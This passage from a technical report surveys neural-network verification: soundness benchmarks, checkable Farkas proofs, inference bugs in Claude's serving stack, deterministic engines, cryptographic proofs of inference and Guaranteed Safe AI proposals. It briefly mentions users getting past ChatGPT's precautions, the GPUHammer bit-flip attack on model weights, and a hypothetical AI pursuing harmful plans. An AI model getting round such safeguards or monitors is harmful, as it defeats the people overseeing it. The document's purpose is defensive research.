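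Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed this bug, because both relied on the same faulty code and agreed with each other. Marabou's developers suspected that the problem in Marabou came from its connection to part of the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody had found the exact cause.

SAT ReLU takes a different approach. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them with a solution and half without, and turned each into a network in much the same way as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. The puzzles have between 2 and 100 variables. A counterexample has to meet two conditions:

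- The first output must be at least 1, which means that the input solves the puzzle.
- The second output must be at most 0, which rules out inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1.

An attack that gradually adjusts an input may reach a value such as 0.999999, which is very close to a solution but does not count as one. Half of the puzzles have no solution, so they also test whether a verifier can rule out every combination.

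Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright all answered the 100 questions correctly in 2026. CORA got 99 right and one wrong. SuperSimple got 65 right and 14 wrong.

The 2026 contest also included 60 questions from a version of SoundnessBench. According to the description published in 2025, every property in that year's version was false, so a developer could have programmed a tool never to answer "holds". The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. α,β-CROWN answered 59 questions correctly and one incorrectly, for 440 points. Vibecheck answered 53 with no mistakes and won with 530. α,β-CROWN's result is less informative than the others because its team proposed these questions.

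Test questions can reveal a bug only if they use the feature that contains it. Many verifiers had worked with convolutional networks for years before anyone tested them on overlapping pooling windows with a hidden counterexample. ACT uses a more general safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within the computed bounds. Any output outside the bounds proves them wrong, but bounds that wrongly exclude only one rare output would probably pass.

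### A proof that a second program can check

None of these tests shows that a particular "holds" answer is correct. To show that, the verifier has to produce a proof. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, which uses simplex and splits on ReLU units, much as Reluplex does.

Their method uses the *Farkas lemma*, a result about systems of linear inequalities. If such a system has no solution, it is always possible to multiply the inequalities by numbers that are zero or more and add them up to get an impossible statement. For example, take these three:

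- y − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −2

Together, the first two inequalities imply that y is at most 1, but the third requires y to be at least 2. Adding all three gives 0 ≤ −1, so no x and y can satisfy them all. The list of multipliers used in the sum, here all 1, is a *Farkas certificate*. Gokavarapu's refutation in the section on MIPVerify used the same kind of certificate.

The lemma covers linear conditions, and ReLU isn't linear, so a proof about a network also has to record the splits. Suppose the network is a single unit, y = ReLU(x), with x at most 1, and the question is whether y can reach 2:

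1. **The unit is on.** Then y = x, which includes y − x ≤ 0. The three inequalities above give 0 ≤ −1.
2. **The unit is off.** Then y ≤ 0. Adding −y ≤ −2 gives 0 ≤ −2.

The unit must be either on or off, so y can't reach 2. The proof is a tree that branches once, with a certificate at the end of each branch. For a larger network, the tree branches wherever Marabou split on a unit.

Marabou describes the network by linear equations, one for each unit and output, and gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. This keeps certificates compact, because each needs only one multiplier per equation. In the first branch above, the equation is x − y = 0. With x at most 1 and y at least 2, the left side can't exceed 1 − 2 = −1, so it can't be 0. The checker uses the sign of each variable's coefficient to choose between its limits. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and five outputs, so the certificate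 for each branch is a list of roughly 305 numbers. Simplex can produce these numbers as it runs, so Marabou doesn't need a second search.

The proof also has to justify any limits that Marabou tightened along the way. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the method with a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

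v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂),  v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = 2v₂ − v₁

Can y be 4 or more?

1. Since x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ is at least 0, the sum going into the second unit is at most 1.
2. If the sum going into a ReLU unit is at most 1, so is its output. This gives v₂ ≤ 1.
3. The last equation requires 2v₂ − v₁ − y to be 0. But v₂ is at most 1, v₁ is at least 0 and y would be at least 4, so the expression is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2.

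Step 1 has its own certificate. Step 2 is a fixed rule about ReLU, so the checker only needs to confirm that the proof applied it to an actual pair of variables. The proof in the paper also splits on the second unit, but the limit in step 2 makes that unnecessary.

### The Imandra checker

The first program for checking Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic. It was much simpler than Marabou, but it could still contain bugs and make rounding errors. For example, it could compute a slightly negative total for a certificate whose true total is zero, and would then accept an invalid proof.

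Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The programmer can write a program and prove facts about that same program, without first translating it into a separate mathematical model. Imandra also computes with exact numbers, so the checker has no rounding errors. It works through the tree from the top:

1. At each branching point, it confirms that the two branches are the on and off cases of one ReLU unit.
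2. It checks the certificate for every tightened limit, then updates the limit.
3. At the end of each branch, it computes the combination that the certificate describes and confirms that it is negative.
4. It accepts the proof only if every step passes.

The central part of this program has been proved correct in Imandra. The proof shows that if the combination in step 3 is negative, the inequalities have no solution, and neither do the equations and limits that Marabou was trying to satisfy. A similar result has been proved for the tightened limits.

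The second half of the Farkas lemma states that every system without a solution has a certificate. They didn't need to prove this in Imandra, because the checker would just reject a proof if its certificate were missing. They proved several facts about how the tree covers the possible cases, but left the proof of the whole checker's correctness to future work. A mistake in the unproved code could therefore still let a bad proof through.

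Exact arithmetic is slow. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) reports an initial test of an earlier version of the checker on proofs about ACAS Xu networks. It took about 150 times as long as the C++ program, though less than 40 minutes for every proof. That may be acceptable for a safety-critical system that needs checking once, but VNN-COMP allows only 116 seconds to answer an ACAS Xu question. Part of the delay came from storing vectors as plain lists, which are easier to prove facts about than faster structures. The earlier version could also save time by skipping the checks on tightened limits, but this would leave those steps unverified.

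### Proofs from other verifiers

Zhou and colleagues point out that a checker of this kind works only for the verifier it was built for, while a test like SoundnessBench works for any verifier. This limit matters because the tools that now win the contest don't use simplex, though in principle they could supply similar certificates. For example, α,β-CROWN also computes its bounds by multiplying and adding inequalities, so it could record the slopes and multipliers for each piece of the problem, and another program could redo the sums exactly. But the record would have to cover every piece the search examines, and there can be a very large number of them.

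Ladner and colleagues cite two later papers on proof production, *Abstraction-based proof production in formal verification of neural networks* (2025), by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, and *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs* (2026), by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer. Duong and Nguyen are the developers of NeuralSAT, so proof production is no longer confined to Marabou's developers. In both 2025 and 2026, the contest's organisers described having a proof for every "holds" answer as a longer-term goal.

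### What a checked proof assumes about the network

The Imandra checker receives two things from Marabou: the proof and the question that the proof answers. The question is a table of equations, a list of limits and a list of ReLU units. The checker confirms that the proof fits this question, but it never sees the exported ONNX file. A user who wants to draw a conclusion about that file has to make several further assumptions:

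- **The equations describe the file.** If Marabou misread a layer, it could write down equations for the wrong network and then supply a flawless proof about them. The average pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was a mistake of this kind. Nobody can prove that the equations match the file until ONNX has a formal semantics.
- **The starting limits are correct.** The question includes limits for the units inside the network, which Marabou works out from the limits on the inputs. The checker verifies later changes to these limits but takes the original ones as given. If rounding made one of them slightly too tight, the proof could miss a counterexample, as in the section on MIPVerify.
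- **The property has been translated correctly.** The limits on the inputs and outputs have to express the property that the user cares about.
- **The checker runs correctly.** The proof about the checker applies to its code in Imandra. Users also rely on Imandra itself, and on the compiler if they run the faster compiled version.

Even if all of these hold, the proof is about exact real numbers. It can establish theoretical soundness for one answer but not practical soundness, because the equations leave out the deployed program's rounding.

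Replaying a counterexample avoids most of these assumptions. The organisers run the exported file itself, so if a tool has misread a layer, its false counterexample will usually fail. Proofs aren't tested this way, but a developer could partly make up for this by comparing the deployed program's outputs on random inputs with those computed from Marabou's equations. A misread pooling layer would probably show up within a few runs.

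## A language model service that ran its models incorrectly

Checks made before deployment can't rule out later mistakes, because engineers keep changing the software that runs a network. In August and September 2025, three such mistakes made the language model Claude give some users worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, by Claude's maker Anthropic, describes them.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. The network then runs again with that token added to the text. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, so it uses several different programs to run the same weights.

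### Three overlapping faults

The first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for upcoming support for inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The postmortem doesn't explain why the long-input configuration gave worse answers.

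The second fault, which began on August 25, was a wrong setting on the servers with Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected three models, one of them until September 2.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

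### How the most likely token disappeared

When Claude draws a token at random, the software first excludes very unlikely ones. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. The third fault could remove the best candidate at this stage:

1. The model computes probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16. Part of the TPU works in 32-bit arithmetic, so the compiler, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits to save time.
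2. Operations running at different precisions could disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed its cause.
4. The workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled code returned completely wrong results.

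Anthropic gives no numbers for the mismatch in step 2, but a simplified example shows how it could happen. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010. BF16 can store only multiples of about 0.002 in this range, so it rounds the value to 0.4004. If one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, the second operation discards every token, including the most probable one.

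The bug in step 4 was harder to find because its effects changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which turned out to be only slightly less efficient, and ran some more operations at 32-bit precision.

### Why evaluations missed the faults

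Users noticed the problems first. Their complaints in early August looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic started investigating only when the complaints kept increasing towards the end of the month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

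The first fault would have been hard to measure anyway because it affected so few requests. If Anthropic had put 1,000 test questions to the live service in early August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight, its score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. The score of a model that gets 80% of the questions right varies by about 1.3 points through chance alone.

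### What a proof about the weights would have covered

Verifiers can't handle a model anywhere near Claude's size. But suppose somebody had proved that, for a certain set of English prompts, Claude's network never gives a Thai token the highest score. Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure, and none of them involved a change to the weights, so the proof would have remained true throughout:

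- **Wrong servers.** The proof would describe the weights under one configuration. If the long-input configuration changed the calculation, the misrouted requests ran a different function.
- **Wrong setting.** The theoretical network would still rank Thai tokens below others, but the running program could give them a high probability.
- **Missing token.** The network's scores could be correct, and the program would still discard the best token afterwards.

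All three were therefore execution mistakes. A proof that allowed for rounding error would not have prevented them either, because the approximate method returned results that were wrong, not just slightly inaccurate.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to the product around the model:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. It reversed this on April 7.
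- On March 26, it deployed a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful. This bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

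Anthropic says the software running the models was unaffected. So the network apparently computed the right function, but the surrounding product gave it different inputs and settings. Even a proof that the deployed program computes the network correctly would not have revealed these problems.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Setting the *temperature* to 0 turns off random sampling, so the software always chooses the most probable token. The same prompt can still give different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together.

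A server processes requests from many users together, as a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the answer to one person's prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service.

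Thinking Machines Lab points out that language models generating text rarely use operations that depend on the order in which parallel threads finish, though many people blame that unpredictable order for results that vary. A request gives the same result if the whole batch is the same, but the user who sent it can't control the rest of the batch.

To measure the effect, the lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a tiny difference in rounding can change the rest of the text.

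The lab then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the new kernels were slower. With a smaller Qwen3 model on one graphics processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds after the attention kernel was improved.

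### When the memory changes

Hardware can also alter the weights after the program has loaded them correctly. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrates this on NVIDIA graphics processors with a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The flipped bits reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%.

Flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight if the bit is in the exponent. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A proof about the stored file would still be correct, and so would the result of a check that the server had loaded the right file, if the check ran before the bit flipped.

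### Reference runs and monitoring

The most direct check is to run the same input through a slower implementation that engineers trust, and compare the results. This helped with Anthropic's compiler bug, which engineers reduced to a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. But a comparison finds such a bug only if the test reproduces the conditions that trigger it, including the batch size. The comparison must also allow for ordinary rounding differences, so it can miss a fault that changes the results by less than that allowance.

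Operators can instead monitor the live service for symptoms. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it added tests for unexpected characters. These tests should catch a repeat of the second fault, but they wouldn't catch a fluent answer slightly worse than it should be. In 2026, Anthropic's evaluations and internal use again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

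### Deterministic engines

If an engine always gives the same scores for the same prompt, engineers can check for an exact match with a reference instead of allowing a tolerance. Deterministic modes, which ensure this, have spread quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. SGLang's main competitor, vLLM, also has one.

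These modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied the batch, the way the server split up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier results. It also compared scores computed while generating a text with scores computed by reading the finished text back in. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons gave scores identical to the last bit. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention kernels.

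| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Many of these differences are probably too small to change the chosen token. Still, the results for Gemma show that keeping the order fixed under one kind of variation doesn't guarantee that it stays fixed under others. For example, the method the FA3 kernels use depends partly on the length of the longest text in the batch.

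Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti, and two machine-checked proofs support its determinism. One shows that scheduling and the reuse of stored results never change a kernel's inputs for a given request. The other shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order. Both proofs depend on the compiler and the graphics processor working correctly. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than the default modes.

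Estimates of how much determinism slows inference vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a deterministic answer, batch-invariant kernels cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the usual fast kernels and controls the shape of the batches instead, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) measured about 1.8% more delay with its own deterministic kernels. These systems ran different models under different loads, so the figures can't be compared directly.

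Determinism also doesn't make an engine correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine would be deterministic if it gave every token a score of zero and always returned the same token. For verification, the main benefit of determinism is the fixed summation order that Szász and colleagues called for.

### Proving that an answer came from given weights

Customers of a closed model can't check an answer by rerunning the model, because they don't have the weights. A cryptographic proof of inference would let them check it without the weights. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced the answer from the customer's prompt.

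Matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and many systems check these with the *sumcheck protocol*, which saves the client from adding up the terms. Take 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 = 17, and suppose a dishonest provider claims that the total is 18:

1. The provider must state the sums of the two pairs, 3 + 5 and 2 + 7. The true values are 8 and 9, so it has to lie about at least one. Say it gives 8 and 10.
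2. The client treats the two values as points on a straight line, at positions 0 and 1, and picks a random position, say 5. The true line, 8 + X, gives 13. The false one, 8 + 2X, gives 18.
3. The client extends the numbers inside the pairs in the same way. The line from 3 to 2 reaches −2 at position 5, and the line from 5 to 7 reaches 15. They add up to 13, so the provider has to lie again to defend 18.
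4. After one more round a single number is left, and the client checks it against the commitment.

Two different lines cross at most once, so the false claim passes a round only if the client happens to pick the point where they cross. A sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only n rounds. For products of two numbers, the lines become curves, but the argument is similar. In practice, a hash function supplies the random choices, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone. For functions that aren't simple arithmetic, the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

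Unlike a verifier's proof, this kind concerns one answer rather than a whole region of inputs, and it leaves a tiny chance that a false claim will pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for a system that proves the output of language models.

Sable shows why rounding is a problem here too. These proofs need a function with exactly one correct result, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't provide. Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer version that makes every rounding step and sampling decision deterministic. The proof system computes with remainders after division by a prime close to 2³¹, so different numbers can have the same remainder, and a false equation could come out true. Solberg rules this out by proving limits on every quantity.

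### What these proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the reported costs of several systems. The table adds Solberg's figures for Sable and FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in November 2026, and converts all the costs to the same unit. The systems use different hardware and prove different things, so only large differences in cost mean much.

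| System | Model | Parameters | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | 680 |
| zkLLM | 13B model | 13 billion | 390 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 23 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 19 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 9 |

FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which helps to explain its speed.

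For a request of 4,096 tokens, Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. This costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would expose them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights and its proofs are about 19 MB, but by default each proof covers only one token.

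Checking random parts of the calculation takes less computing time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's method committed to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then revealed only those along a path through the network. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

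*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses sampling to address a more basic objection, that an integer version "is not what runs" in a commercial service. It leaves the floating-point model unchanged and checks whether randomly chosen blocks of the calculation stay within proved rounding limits. If half the blocks are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. But at this setting, the guarantee doesn't rule out a provider getting just under half of the computation wrong on every answer. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 691 checks instead of 105 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

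### Faithful computation of a bad model

Sable's proof covers the choice of tokens as well as the network, so a provider using it could not have produced valid proofs for answers affected by Anthropic's second or third fault. It would also have detected the first fault if the wrong servers computed a different function. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so it could miss a sampling fault. Neither kind of proof would show that a product had deleted useful text from the prompt before sending it to the model.

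A valid proof of inference also doesn't show that the answer is true or safe. If a model gives dangerous advice, the provider can still prove that the committed weights produced it. If advisories from the ACAS Xu networks led to a collision, each one could likewise have a valid proof.

Evidence about a model's behaviour may also not apply to the version that the proof covers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. A developer who had tested the original for safety would have to test the integer version again.

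In principle, a verifier could prove a property of the integer function, and a proof of inference could then show that each answer came from that function, whatever compiler or chip the provider used. The obstacle to combining the two proofs is scale. α,β-CROWN only partly succeeded in verifying vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while proofs of inference now cover models with hundreds of billions.

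## Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, so that its developer could show in advance that serious harm is very unlikely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that reports no experiments, sets out a general plan for this. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex.

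They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

### The three parts of a guarantee

The plan combines three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically what happens in the world when the system produces a given output.
- **A safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
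- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The verifiers in earlier sections mostly checked a network's outputs and had no world model. Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions had all three parts, with equations of motion as its world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. These are some of the levels:

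| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | Trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws (4) |
| Specification (0–7) | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want in every context (7) |
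| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated search for failures (4) | Sound bound on the probability of failure (9) |

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step. Then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

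(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts once a second for an hour, n is 3,600. The guarantee is then 99.6% if ε is one in a million, but only 2.7% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't give a value for ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with reality. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is no more than one in a million would take about three million steps without an error, and the result would apply only to similar conditions.

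### Proving something simpler than the network

The plan allows an alternative to verifying a network with billions of weights, which is to verify each output before anyone uses it. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, and a verifier checks that the new program does the same thing as the old one. This check doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it can be trusted.

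Another option is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the plan, describes a tool that extracted the algorithm a small network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it in Python. His group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The compact proofs about small transformers instead bound the accuracy of the network itself.

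A third option is to leave the network in charge but add a monitor and a simple backup controller. Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second and can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The backup controller brakes at 5. The monitor checks every tenth of a second whether the car could still stop in time:

1. If the network accelerates until the next check, the car covers 2.0 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second.
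2. From that speed it needs another 41.2 metres to stop.
3. So at 20 metres per second, the monitor must switch to the backup if a stationary obstacle is less than about 43.2 metres away.

The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size. But it depends on the world model. If ice limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop from its original speed. So the monitor also has to check that the model's assumptions still hold. And if a neural network measures the distance to the obstacle, somebody has to verify that network too.

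For a chatbot, the backup could simply refuse to answer. But the monitor would have to know which answers are harmful.

### Defining harm

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, another co-author, describes the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive. A common objection is that nobody can write a formal definition of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe much of this difficulty. Whether advice harms somebody depends on many facts about that person and the world. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs. Developers could measure something that usually accompanies harm, but a system optimised to score well on that measure may cause harm in ways the measure doesn't detect. Misinformation is especially difficult because a genuine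 photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, and a developer can't know where a user will post it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise what they want from a system. That is true, but developers who train a model on human feedback don't usually claim to have proved it harmless. More convincingly, Dalrymple and colleagues propose defining safety for a whole system instead of each component. It is hard to specify formally what counts as a self-driving car recognising a pedestrian correctly, and much easier to specify that the car must not hit one. They also suggest starting with narrow requirements, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

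### Modelling the world

Another of the plan's examples is a system that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model this system would need. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body contains about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the request for such a model to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

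The proponents have several replies:

- **The guarantee can allow for uncertainty.** Martinez Suñe points out that the plan doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm.
- **The model can leave out detail.** It only has to include every effect that matters to the specification, and it can overstate the range of possible outcomes.
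- **Every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world.** A world model states them openly, so that regulators and others can challenge them.
- **Dangerous AI would itself need good models.** If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible.

The last argument is weak because an AI system with a harmful plan only has to predict how that plan will unfold, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The model the AI uses for its predictions might also be encoded in a neural network in a form nobody can audit.

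Overstating the range of outcomes has the same drawback as the relaxations in the section on image classifiers, because nothing can be proved from a range that is too wide. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. This could work for pedestrians, whose speed is limited. But a critic in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could model human psychology this way. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way, no message can be proved harmless.

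A narrower specification can avoid the need for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of those pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body, though it wouldn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

### Measuring the starting conditions

Even perfect laws of physics wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also depends on the initial state of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, since this depends on the state of human cells. They say developers should infer such facts from data and allow conservatively for what remains unknown.

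That answer works when a few measurements describe the situation. For aircraft, a verifier can cover a whole range of positions and speeds instead of assuming exact values. It helps much less with people. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. A developer could allow for every brain state consistent with the available measurements, but the range would be so large that the guarantee would probably be useless.

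### Bugs in verified software

Conventional software offers evidence about how well proofs work in practice, without the difficulties of neural networks. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several servers, and each came with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

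| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to networks and disks | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true |
| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

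The last row is impressive, because these protocols are very hard to implement and the researchers searched for more than eight months. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in the first category. But proved code can still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. Verdi crashed once because a function generated from proved code ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

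The other specification bug is the most relevant to AI safety. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require this feature. The developers said they had known about the omission, but they disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues about what the specification should guarantee. Concepts in this field are far more precise than "harm", yet experts can still disagree about what a proof covers.

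Three systems are a small sample, but a test in 2026 had a similar result. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct in the language Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked it with 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a crash in the archive reader, which had no proofs, and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

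### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas described here, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme originally aimed to build AI systems that manage things like power grids with quantified guarantees. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

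ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems, and Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director.

In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA invited teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

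This work has good precedents. Ammann cites an earlier US military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But the immediate goal is now mostly to use AI to prove other software correct, not to prove AI systems safe. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

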